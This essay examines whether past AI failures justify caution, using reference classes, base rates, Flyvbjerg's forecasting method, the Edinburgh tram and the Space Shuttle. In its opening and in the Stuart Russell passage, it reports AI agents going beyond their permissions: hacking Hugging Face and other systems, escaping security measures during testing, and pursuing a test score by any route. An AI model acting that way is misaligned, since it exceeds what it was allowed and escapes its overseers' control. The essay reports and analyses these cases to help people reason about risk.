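# Past failures of AI systems as a reason for caution: how to judge the argument, and how to reason from reference classes

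## The argument from past failures and the argument from successes

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over incidents in which its artificial agents had acted without authorisation, including a July attack on the software platform Hugging Face, as KPBS reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An artificial agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Some people conclude from such failures that developers should hesitate before building the next system. Others answer that many systems have worked, so the failures came from bad design and a careful builder can avoid them. Engineers, insurers and regulators meet both arguments whenever someone proposes a new aircraft or reactor, and philosophers of probability have argued about the underlying problem since the nineteenth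 century.

### The two arguments

The argument from past failures runs:

1. Earlier systems failed.
2. The next system is like them.
3. So the next system will probably fail.

The argument from successes runs:

1. Some systems of the same kind have worked.
2. The systems that failed had worse designs than the systems that worked.
3. So the failures came from bad design, and a builder can avoid them.

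The argument from past failures follows a pattern that logicians call a statistical syllogism: a certain proportion of things of kind F have property G, this thing is an F, so this thing has G with that probability. The premises can be true and the conclusion false, which is normal for reasoning about the future. But the argument needs the proportion of earlier systems that failed, and a list of failures doesn't provide it, however long the list is. If three earlier systems in a thousand failed, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that the next one will probably work.

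The argument from successes has a different gap. One working system refutes the claim that systems of this kind always fail, but few people who urge caution claim that. If developers have built 100 agents, of which 60 failed and 40 worked, both arguments start from a true premise, and the 40 successes don't change the fact that 60 failed. The argument from successes therefore depends on its premise about design, which the successes alone cannot establish. If all 100 agents had the same design and each had a 60% chance of failing, about 40 would still have worked, and design would explain none of the difference between them and the rest. The arguer has to identify, without looking at the outcomes, something that the working systems had and the failed ones lacked. If people call a design bad because it failed, then "no well-designed system has ever failed" is true by definition and doesn't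 help predict whether the next system will fail.

### Three claims that people run together

Disputes about past failures often slide between these claims:

- The next system is likely to fail.
- The builders of earlier systems could have avoided their failures.
- This builder will avoid such failures now.

A past failure was avoidable if the system's builders could have prevented it with the knowledge and money they had. Predicting whether the current builder will avoid the same failure means judging how they will act, which depends on haste, budget, competence and whether anybody checks. Even an entirely avoidable failure can happen again, because people often do not do what they could.

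California's complaint alleges this pattern. The state's attorney general calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office says that OpenAI kept testing more powerful models despite evidence that its security measures could not reliably contain them, as TheWrap reported in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. A court would have to test these allegations, but if they are true, OpenAI could have avoided the failure and did not. OpenAI has replied that it is strengthening its safeguards and testing its agents in more isolated environments. Even if we accept the state's whole account of July, we still don't know whether to believe this reply, because it concerns what OpenAI will do now.

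Some arithmetic shows how far apart the claims can be. Let *r* be the chance that the next system fails in one of the familiar ways if its builder takes no new precautions. Let *q* be the chance that the builder takes the right precautions and that they work. Let *n* be the chance that the system fails only in some way nobody has seen before. Then:

*probability of failure* = *r*(1 − *q*) + *n*

If *r* is 30%, *q* is 20% and *n* is 5% (all invented values), the probability of failure is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.05, or 29%. Even though every past failure in this example was avoidable, the forecast is barely lower than the 30% one would have given without knowing that. Bringing it down requires evidence about this builder showing that *q* is high.

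A failure that nobody could have foreseen the first time can also be easy for the next builder to avoid, because engineers learned from it what to test for. So a defender of a new system does not need to prove that the old failures were avoidable, and proving it helps less than one might think.

### The basic terms

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate what will happen in a new case. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome of interest occurred. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) gives the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. That figure presumably came from statistics on women with a particular genetic mutation, which would make those women the reference class and 87% the base rate. Doctors who grouped patients differently could have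 given her a different number.

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, such as miles, flights, test runs or reactor-years. Without it, a count of failures is nearly impossible to interpret. KPBS reports that California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty losses of control in 800 test runs would be a rate of one in ten, while eighty in eight million would be one in a hundred thousand. Both rates would be worrying, but they would call for different decisions.

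Taking the outside view means judging a case by the record of similar cases, while taking the inside view means judging it by its own details and plans. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who plan from the inside view tend to underestimate costs, delays and risks. The argument from past failures takes the outside view, and a builder who says "we have fixed the fault" takes the inside view, so Kahneman and Tversky's finding is a reason to discount the builder's assurances. The assurances still deserve some weight, because the builder may know about a real change in the design that the old record cannot reflect. A weakness of the outside view is that someone must first decide which cases are similar.

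### The reference class problem

The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary man, John Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. Smith belongs to all three classes, and logic alone doesn't determine which one we should use to estimate his chance of living another year.

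Venn distinguished a mild and an aggravated form of the reference class problem. In the mild form, the classes are nested, as Englishmen are within men and men within animals. If we want to predict something about Smith, an Englishman, a narrower class resembles him more closely but contains fewer cases, and at some point there are too few to yield a stable proportion. In the aggravated form, the classes only partly overlap. Suppose nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) benefit from it. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite answers to whether Smith, who is also consumptive, should go. Venn remarked that in practice we would go by the state of Smith's lungs, since lungs probably matter more to health than birthplace does. That judgment relies on knowledge about causes, which neither statistic provides.

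Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, described the reference class problem in 1949, using the name it still has. He wrote that to find the probability of a single future event, we must first place it in a suitable reference class, but that an event fits into many classes, "from which different probabilities will result".

A new AI agent is in John Smith's position on the day of its release:

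- It is a software release. Software has an enormous record, in which faults are common and most of them hurt nobody.
- It is an agent with tool access, meaning that it can run code or open websites as well as write text. That record is only a few years long, and Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have said that their systems hacked into places where they should not have been, according to KPBS.
- It is the product of one laboratory, with that laboratory's habits and history.
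- It is a new general-purpose technology, like electricity or the car. This class has few members, and their effects took decades to appear.

Depending on the reference class, a "failure" may be a bug, an unauthorised action, a lapse by a company or a lasting harm to society. Agents with tool access are a subclass of software, so choosing between those two classes is the mild form of Venn's reference class problem. Agents with tool access and the products of one laboratory only partly overlap, because the laboratory makes other things and other laboratories also make agents, so choosing between these classes is the aggravated form.

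The two sides in the California case place the agents in different reference classes. The attorney general blames "an internal culture at OpenAI", the Los Angeles Times reports, which implies that the relevant record is that of one firm. OpenAI's spokesman told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, which implies that the whole industry's record is relevant. Elsewhere, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared AI safeguards with seat belts and traffic laws, which puts AI in the same class as cars. The agents belong to all of these classes, and each class makes a different forecast seem natural.

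### Hájek's extension, and a reply

The frequentist theory defines a probability as a share of cases in a class, so it has to specify the class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that rival theories of probability have their own versions of this problem. The classical theory counts favourable cases among equally possible ones, so someone has to decide how to divide the possibilities into cases. On the logical theory, a probability measures how strongly the evidence supports a statement, so it depends on which evidence one includes and the language one uses to describe it. The propensity theory treats a probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and the same set-up can be described in many ways. Subjectivists take probabilities to be degrees of belief, but once they require a reasonable person's beliefs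 to fit the known frequencies, they must say which frequencies.

Some interpretations of probability avoid the reference class problem, such as a subjectivism that requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent with one another. Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's decisions. In the dispute about AI, a forecaster who says that her 10% is an expert judgement unrelated to reference classes should still explain which past cases led her to 10% rather than 1%.

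Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, John Smith has no unconditional probability of reaching 61, only a probability given that he is, say, a consumptive Englishman aged 50. An advantage of this view is that it makes people state the reference class they are using. Höltgen objects that it does not determine the probability, since two mortality tables for consumptive Englishmen aged 50 can differ.

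Höltgen also denies that the reference class problem is actually a problem. He treats every probability as the output of a prediction method and requires only that the method be calibrated, meaning that over a given set of events, the predicted probabilities should add up to the number of events that occur. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so one picks a method expected to be calibrated on the set one cares about. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* supports a more limited version of this view, that statistical tools can shrink the problem when forecasters make many predictions at once but cannot solve it for an individual case. If two methods disagree about thousands of cases, a statistician can count what happened in those cases and correct the worse method, which isn't possible with a single case.

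Venn saw the same contrast. An insurance office could price Smith's voyage from either table and be right on average across many customers, as long as customers of each kind kept arriving in the usual proportions, but Smith travels only once. A regulator who approves hundreds of similar agents is in roughly the office's position, and Höltgen's answer works fairly well there. It works less well for a laboratory deciding on one system far more capable than its predecessors. Höltgen says calibration is useful over events that matter equally to the person deciding, and if a system's failure would be catastrophic, there may be no other events that matter as much.

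### Why likeness needs an argument

Both arguments depend on the premise that the next system is like the earlier ones. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone cannot prove that the future will resemble the past, and that citing how well this assumption has worked so far already presupposes it. Statistics cannot prove the assumption either, but it shows where the assumption is needed. Höltgen borrows a standard bound for samples from a finite population: the share of samples of size *d* in which the average prediction error exceeds the population's by at least *ε* is at most exp(−*dε*²/2), and the same bound holds for errors that fall short. If a method's average error across the population is 0.2, at most about one in ten samples of 200 cases would show an average error below 0.05, and with 500 cases the share falls to at most about 0.4%. A long record therefore seldom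 misleads, provided that the past and future cases come from the same population. The two sides dispute whether a redesigned agent comes from the same population as the old ones, and no bound of this kind can settle that.

Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, sharpened the difficulty in the 1950s. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two claims lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date. Goodman concluded that only some predicates are projectible, meaning that observed cases support extending them to new ones. He thought these predicates are distinguished by entrenchment, a history of use in predictions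 that held up.

The claim "agents failed until this generation, and from now on they work" has the same structure as a claim that uses "grue", and it is compatible with every failure so far. It becomes a serious claim when the builder explains what has changed and why the change is relevant to those failures. People who argue for caution likewise have to explain why past failures are relevant to the system in question. "AI has failed before" covers a chess program that lost, a chatbot that invented a court case and an agent that broke into another company's servers, and the fact that all three are called AI failures is no evidence that they had the same cause.

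Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a projection of this kind in November 2026. The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’* reports him saying that loss-of-control events have so far occurred in cyberspace but "could easily occur in financial markets". OpenAI had described the July attack as a by-product of its models' attempts to solve the test it had set them. Russell's inference from cyberspace to finance is a good one if the models attacked because they were pursuing a score by any route that worked, since a trading agent pursuing profit plausibly has the same tendency. The inference is much weaker if the attack depended on something peculiar to a hacking test.

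## How reference-class forecasting works on building projects

Reference-class forecasting uses records of finished projects to predict how a new one will turn out. It grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's attempt to correct experts' guesses. Planners of roads and railways have hundreds of finished projects and can compare each one's budget with its final cost, whereas people who try to learn from past AI failures have few cases and no settled way of counting them.

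### Correcting an expert's guess

Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (1977, published 1979) describes an editor who has just read a novel. Only one in twenty novels of its type has impressed him more, so he will probably predict sales in the top 5%. In doing so, he treats his impressions as a perfect guide to sales. If they were useless for predicting sales, his best prediction would be the average for such novels. Since they are somewhat useful, the best prediction lies between that average and his guess.

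Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes are known or can be estimated.
2. Find the average outcome in the class and how widely the outcomes vary.
3. Ask the expert for an intuitive estimate of the new case.
4. Assess how well such estimates have predicted outcomes, as a correlation *r* that runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect prediction).
5. Move the estimate towards the class average:

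*corrected estimate* = *class average* + *r* × (*intuitive estimate* − *class average*)

Suppose past projects overran their budgets by 40% on average, a planner expects an overrun of 5%, and *r* is 0.3. The corrected estimate is 40 + 0.3 × (5 − 40), or 29.5%. The planner's knowledge of the project lowers the forecast by only 10.5 percentage points from the average.

Where nobody has kept records of past predictions, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking the expert how often he could tell which of two books would sell more. If he would be right for a proportion *p* of pairs, then 2*p* − 1 is a rough substitute for *r*, the correlation between predictions and outcomes. For an editor who is right 80% of the time, this gives 0.6. If he predicts sales of 12,000 for a book in a class that averages 4,000, the corrected figure is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800. Kahneman and Tversky warn that experts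 may set *r* too high, because people remember striking cases in which their first impression was right.

The formula assumes that the expert's guesses centre on the class average and vary about as much as real outcomes do, so that a guess of 5% means the project looks much better than most. If planners forecast 5% for every project, a 5% forecast for this one is no reason to think it is better than most, and the best forecast stays at 40%. An analyst can check the assumption by asking the expert what share of past projects looked more promising than this one, and what share turned out better than his estimate. If the two shares are about equal, the formula applies.

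Experts also give ranges that are too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people state a range they are 98% sure of, the true value typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time, instead of 2%. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case should be √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the range for its class. If *r* is 0.3, the planner in the example should give a range 95% as wide as the range for the class.

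Knowing a project well does little to help planners predict when it will finish, because they tend to consider possible delays one at a time, while a building opens on time only if nothing delays it. If ten independent things could go wrong, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Someone who asks how long similar buildings usually take doesn't need to list the possible delays.

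*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story about Kahneman, who once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had already known this record when he made his own estimate but hadn't used it.

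### Reading the risk from finished projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, turned the idea into a procedure for public works. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same type and calculates how far each one, after adjusting for inflation, exceeded its budget at the time of the decision to build. Sorting these overruns by size gives a distribution. The funder then chooses an acceptable chance of going over budget and uses the distribution to find the matching uplift, the percentage to add to the new project's estimate.

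For roads, Flyvbjerg had 172 finished projects, of which 80% overran by 32% or less. A funder who accepts a 20% chance of an overrun should therefore add 32%, turning a £100 million estimate into a £132 million budget. Flyvbjerg gives these figures for the three types with full distributions:

| Type of project | Average overrun | Uplift for a 50% chance of overrun | Uplift for a 20% chance of overrun |
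|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |

A typical bridge or tunnel overruns far less than a typical railway, but a cautious funder needs almost the same uplift for both because a minority of bridges and tunnels overrun badly. An average wouldn't show this. For IT systems, the category on the list closest to an AI agent, UK guidance gave only a range of 10% to 200%, taken from an earlier review by the engineering firm Mott MacDonald. Without a distribution, a funder can't match an uplift to a chosen level of risk.

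On average, railways went over budget and carried 51% fewer passengers than forecast. If benefits are proportional to passenger numbers, a railway with average errors in both cost and demand returns about a third of the benefit per pound that its planners promised.

The acceptable risk of an overrun depends on who is paying. A ministry with a large portfolio can accept a 50% chance of going over budget on each project, since savings on some offset losses on others. A city with one tram and no spare money should want 80% or 90% certainty of staying within budget. Even 80% certainty leaves a one-in-five chance of an overrun, and the percentage doesn't indicate how large that overrun would be.

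Flyvbjerg is stricter with planners than Kahneman and Tversky were with their editor. Without evidence that a planner estimates better than others have, he ignores the planner's own view of the likely overrun, which amounts to setting *r* at zero. One reason is that planners may have a motive to mislead. He distinguishes optimism bias, in which people deceive themselves, from strategic misrepresentation, in which they deliberately lower the figures to win approval. A city competing for a national grant loses out if it is the only one to submit an honest estimate. The drawback of the strict rule is that a planner who has found a cheaper way to build gets no credit for it until finished projects confirm the savings.

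### The Edinburgh tram

The first practical use came in October 2004, on a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that neither Flyvbjerg's team nor Kahneman had come across a genuine reference-class forecast of a project's costs and benefits before then. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers from the engineering firm Arup, working for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts instead of the 25%. They estimated that the project would have a 50% chance of staying within a budget of £357 million and an 80% chance of staying within £400 million. They thought even these figures were probably low because the plans were at an early stage. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, a 2013 paper on the same forecast,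 reports that the promoters' proposal was then up for re-evaluation.

The city went on to plan a line from the airport to Newhaven, so nobody can check the 2004 forecast directly against the final cost. The way the council's company, Transport Initiatives Edinburgh, used the method on this later scheme is more instructive.

In 2005 the company classed the Edinburgh tram as "standard civil engineering". *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) points out that this category in the Mott MacDonald review contained three projects, all of them roads. The uplift for the category was 44% of the base cost, and the available funding exceeded the base cost by 54%, so the project looked affordable. The 57% uplift for rail would have exceeded the funding. The company said it was more than 95% certain to stay within its funding, but the rail data implied about a 20% risk of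 overspending.

The business case attributed the choice of class to advice from the people who wrote the review. But the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* reports that the company's risk manager also told the inquiry that the larger allowance for a non-standard project "would just compromise the deliverability of the system". Choosing a class because its allowance is affordable gives no protection against optimism.

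By the final business case of December 2007, the company had dropped the uplift. It put the cost at £498 million, including £49 million for risk, against funding of £545 million. It argued that it had studied the risks thoroughly and had set its allowance at 90% confidence, which is more cautious than usual. But the 90% came from a simulation of risks that its own staff had listed and priced. If they had missed some risks and underpriced others, the simulation would be too optimistic as well, and the real confidence level would be below 90%.

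Adding the rail uplifts to the base estimate of £449 million would have given a budget of about £629 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £705 million for an 80% chance. Both exceed the funding. The tram opened in May 2014, almost three years late and on a shortened route. The council reported a cost of £776.7 million, but the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* gives a best estimate of £835.7 million, because the council had left out items such as compensation to businesses and the cost of borrowing. Both figures include inflation, which the uplifts exclude. In real terms, Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52%, which lies between the rail uplifts for a 50% and an 80% chance, so the result, though a scandal in Edinburgh, was fairly ordinary for a railway.

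The company had studied the problems of earlier tram schemes and planned to avoid them by finishing the design before agreeing a price and moving underground pipes and cables before the track-layers arrived. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry calls this strategy "a sensible response" and blames the failure on the company's not carrying it out. The design was incomplete when the company signed the main contract. On 700 metres of one street, 302 pipes, cables and other utilities were still in the way after the contractor had supposedly finished moving them. The record of past rail projects predicted the costs better than the company's plan did, even though the plan was reasonable and drew on what had gone wrong elsewhere.

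### Evidence and objections

One tram project can't validate a method that forecasts probabilities, and Flyvbjerg is not an independent judge of the method, since he helped write the UK guidance and then served as the inquiry's expert. Governments adopted the method well before anyone had tested it much. Kahneman and Tversky had stressed that their procedures had "not been subjected to systematic evaluation". More than thirty years later, Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, still found little evidence on the method's accuracy, although the UK had by then required uplifts for six years.

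The best direct evidence comes from *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016), which compared the method with two conventional ones using data from real projects. Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws random values for each risk and adds up the results. Earned value management projects the final cost and date from the work done and money spent so far. Reference-class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. This supports preferring it to the other two, though its forecasts can still be far from the actual cost and time.

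A further test would be to follow many projects with budgets set at 80% certainty and see whether about one in five overran. But the forecast can change the outcome. Flyvbjerg concedes that builders may spend a reserve because it is there, in which case costs rise to meet the forecast and the method looks more accurate than it was. To discourage this, he recommends contracts that reward builders for coming in under budget. A reserve can also lower costs, because managers who aren't constantly looking for more money have more time to manage.

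Another difficulty is deciding what to count as an overrun. By the inquiry's best estimate, the Edinburgh tram overran its £545 million budget by 53% and the £498 million in its business case by 68%. The main construction contract rose from £239 million to £427 million, or 79%, for a shorter line. Each of these measures is valid, but a reference class that mixed them would be useless.

The company may have misread its own evidence because it measured overruns from a later starting point than Flyvbjerg does. It looked at seven tram and light-rail schemes in Britain and Ireland and found no overrun above 25%. Half of the projects in Flyvbjerg's rail class overran by 40% or more, so the chance that seven drawn at random would all stay under 25% is below 1%. The seven schemes may have been unusually well run. But the company measured from the price at contract award, by which time much of the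 cost growth may already have happened. Flyvbjerg measures from the decision to build, which is the right starting point for somebody deciding whether to build.

The cause of overruns is also uncertain. Flyvbjerg argues that honest technical errors would fall about equally on both sides of the true cost and would shrink as methods improved, whereas the recorded errors are mostly underestimates and didn't shrink in 70 years. This is good evidence that the estimates are too low, but weaker evidence that planners are deluded or lying. Costs also rise when a client keeps adding stations, and if funders choose whichever projects look cheapest, they will tend to pick the ones with the largest underestimates, even when every planner is honest. Forecasters don't need to know what caused past overruns, as long as the same causes still apply, but anyone trying to prevent overruns does.

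### When the method can be trusted

Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest a reference class of at least 20 to 30 finished projects, which is enough to estimate a typical overrun but not how often extreme ones occur. In their class of 63 light-rail projects, 6% had overruns of 143% or more. If that is the true rate, a class of 20 projects has a 29% chance of containing no overrun that large, and a planner who relied on that class might conclude that such overruns don't happen.

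Reference-class forecasting also needs an outcome that people can measure the same way every time. Money works well, but Kahneman and Tversky noticed that development projects in different technologies are easier to compare by percentage overrun than by cost. Overruns reflect how realistic the planning was, and planners in any field can be unrealistic.

Finally, the causes of overruns have to be stable. Transport costs are predictable partly because planners have improved so little. If they had learned from each overrun, forecasts based on past projects would overstate the risk of another.

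Reference-class forecasting needs finished cases, and there are no past catastrophes of the relevant kind to use for AI. Anyone who wants a probability of an AI catastrophe has to get it some other way. Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that reference classes are harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies. Most building projects avoid these problems because others have finished similar projects, even if the work is new to the people doing it. The UK's transport guidance tells planners to leave catastrophic risks out of their risk estimates.

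Measurement is less of an obstacle, since deaths and financial losses can be counted, although the counts so far come from smaller accidents. Among the causes of failure, the machinery changes with every generation, so we may learn little about a new system from a fault in an old one. Optimism and competition for approval probably change much more slowly. That suggests borrowing Kahneman and Tversky's change of unit and asking how often builders' assurances about safety have held up. We could use the many finished cases to judge how far to discount the next assurance, though not to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

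## Choosing which past cases count

The Edinburgh tram looked affordable because the company behind it compared it with three roads instead of with railways. Anyone who estimates a failure rate also has to choose a reference class, usually either a narrow one with few members or a broad one whose members differ more from the new case.

Suppose a new agent will fail in 10% of its runs, though nobody knows this yet. Agents of all kinds have a true failure rate of 5%, and 1,000 of their runs are on record. A few agents very like the new one have a true rate of 10%, but only 10 of their runs are on record. The typical error of an estimate combines mismatch and chance:

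*typical error* = √(*mismatch*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the true rate in the class, *n* is the number of recorded runs, and the mismatch is the gap between *p* and the new agent's rate. The typical error is about 5 percentage points for the broad class and about 9.5 for the narrow one, so the broad class gives the better estimate even though its true rate differs from the new agent's. The narrow class becomes more accurate than the broad one at about 36 runs. A real forecaster can estimate only the part of the error due to chance, because the mismatch depends on the new agent's failure rate, which is what the forecaster is trying to find out.

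### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. According to NASA, exhaust leaking from one of the Shuttle's two solid rocket boosters had burned through the external fuel tank. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

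The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought this class was too broad, because it included the first few flights of each rocket, when engineers were still discovering design errors. For mature rockets he suggested 1 in 50. Special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate just below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. He gave no count of flights for the two narrower classes, so his figures for them are judgements informed by the record. The rates are also per rocket, and a Shuttle flight used two, which roughly doubles the risk.

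NASA's managers rejected this record because it came from unmanned rockets. For a manned vehicle, according to a NASA safety document, the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

The managers had some reason to propose a narrower class, since people may build and inspect a rocket more carefully when it will carry astronauts. But Feynman's estimate of 1 in 100 already allowed for special care, so to justify 1 in 100,000 the managers needed evidence that care could cut failures by a further factor of 1,000. No earlier crewed vehicle had launched on large solid boosters, so their class contained little besides the Shuttle's own 24 successful flights. Even with a 1 in 25 risk of failure on each flight, there would have been a 38% chance that all 24 succeeded.

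NASA's *Space Shuttle* gives a total of 135 missions. Two ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew, a rate of 1 in 67.5. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%, compared with about one in a million under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. A consulting firm came close to the final rate just after the Challenger accident, when its study for NASA put the risk at 1 in 78, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

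This comparison makes the solid-rocket record look like a better predictor than it was, because only one of the two losses involved a booster. Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003 after foam from the fuel tank punctured its wing, which no record of booster failures could have predicted. A fairer test uses only the 270 booster flights. The table includes an estimate by a federal safety panel. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* reported that the panel had disagreed with NASA's figure weeks before the accident.

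| Source of the estimate | Chance that one booster fails | Failures expected in 270 booster flights |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier solid rockets | 1 in 24 | 11 |
| Feynman, mature rockets | 1 in 50 | 5.4 |
| Feynman, mature rockets with special care | 1 in 100 | 2.7 |
| Federal safety panel | 1 in 1,000 | 0.27 |
| NASA | 1 in 100,000 | 0.003 |

The Shuttle had one booster failure in 270 booster flights. If the failure rate had been 1 in 50, there would have been only about a 3% chance of so few failures, so the boosters were probably safer than Feynman's average mature rocket. Rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 fit the record about equally well. NASA also redesigned the boosters after the accident, so the failure rate may not have been the same for every flight. The record therefore refutes the managers' estimate but doesn't show which of the other classes was best.

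Feynman's step from all rockets to mature ones was also questionable for a vehicle as new as the Shuttle. Cross and Vesely point out in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new launch vehicles have failed in early flights much more often than risk models predicted, because the models usually describe a mature vehicle. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) report a NASA estimate, made with three decades of hindsight, that the first Shuttle flight had a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew. Earlier predictions had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. Flying more often doesn't make a vehicle mature, either. Hamlin (2011) concluded in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its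 main causes.

Narrowing the set of past cases can greatly change an estimated failure rate, as it did for the Shuttle's main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds, equivalent to roughly 500 missions of 500 seconds each, and had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, or once per 31 engine-missions. Counting only the second half of the record, which had three of those failures, gives 1 in 83. Since engineers had apparently fixed many of the faults, Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise, or 1 in 500. That estimate is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about the repairs rather than a count of failures. Other estimates of engine-related mission failure ranged from an independent engineer's 1 or 2 in 100 to the managers' usual 1 in 100,000.

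### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when classes are nested, but not when they only partly overlap. In *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert discuss a rodeo at which only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid. Of the 10 Boy Scouts there, 9 paid, as did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in without paying is 99% if we judge him as a spectator, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian. The narrowest class, Canadian Scouts, contains only Alfred, so it has no reliable statistics to use.

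These figures show that Alfred paid, though this is hard to see from the three percentages. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid in total. At least one of them must therefore be both a Scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. Before choosing between two rates, it is worth checking the underlying records for cases that belong to both classes.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng offered a more systematic rule in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009). He discussed a heroin smuggler whose sentence depended on how much he had carried on earlier trips. The prosecution used figures for other Nigerian couriers caught at the same airport, but the man was also a toll collector, so why not use toll collectors? Cheng treated the choice as a problem of model selection, in which statisticians ask whether an extra distinction improves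 predictions enough to justify the data it uses up. One common measure is the Akaike information criterion:

*AIC* = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of rates the model estimates, *L* is the probability the model gives to the observed record, and a lower score is better. Suppose 60 test runs of AI agents include 12 failures. Runs with web access failed 6 times in 20, and runs without it failed 6 times in 40. A single rate of 20% scores 62.05, and separate rates of 30% and 15% score 62.25, so the criterion narrowly favours a single rate. With 600 runs and the same percentages, separate rates score 586.5 and a single rate scores 602.5, so by this criterion there is enough data to split the runs by web access.

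Statisticians have more than one such criterion, and different criteria can give different answers. With 120 runs, the Akaike criterion favours separate rates, while the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra rates more heavily, favours one. Cheng's rule also needs past cases that differ in the disputed feature. NASA could not have used it to judge whether having a crew made boosters safer, because there was no earlier record of crewed flights on such boosters. Cheng argued that courts can accept imperfect rules because they only have to pick the better of the classes that the two parties propose. That argument does not help an engineer when both proposed classes are bad.

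Roth and Tolbert's method can do more when there are thousands of predictions to check. It collects the cases on which two prediction models differ substantially, and separates those where the first model gives the higher figure from those where it gives the lower. Suppose one model gives 500 agents an average failure probability of 2%, and another gives them 20%. The two can't both be within 8 points of the truth. If 60 of the agents fail, which is 12%, the first model is off by 10 points and the second by 8, and a statistician can correct both. Each correction reduces a model's error, so the process must eventually end, leaving models that rarely disagree by much.

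Roth and Tolbert estimate that it takes about 34,000 outcomes for two fairly accurate models to agree within 5 points on 95% of cases. A laboratory that logs its agents' runs could collect that many, but nobody can collect that many releases of a new generation of models.

The remaining rule is to choose cases that share the cause of failure, as Venn did when he classed John Smith by the state of his lungs. An astronaut on board does not affect a booster seal unless their presence changes how people make or inspect it. A National Academies committee that reviewed NASA's methods favoured estimating a separate probability for each way of failing. It strongly recommended that analysts write down the reasons for each figure, including facts that support a higher figure.

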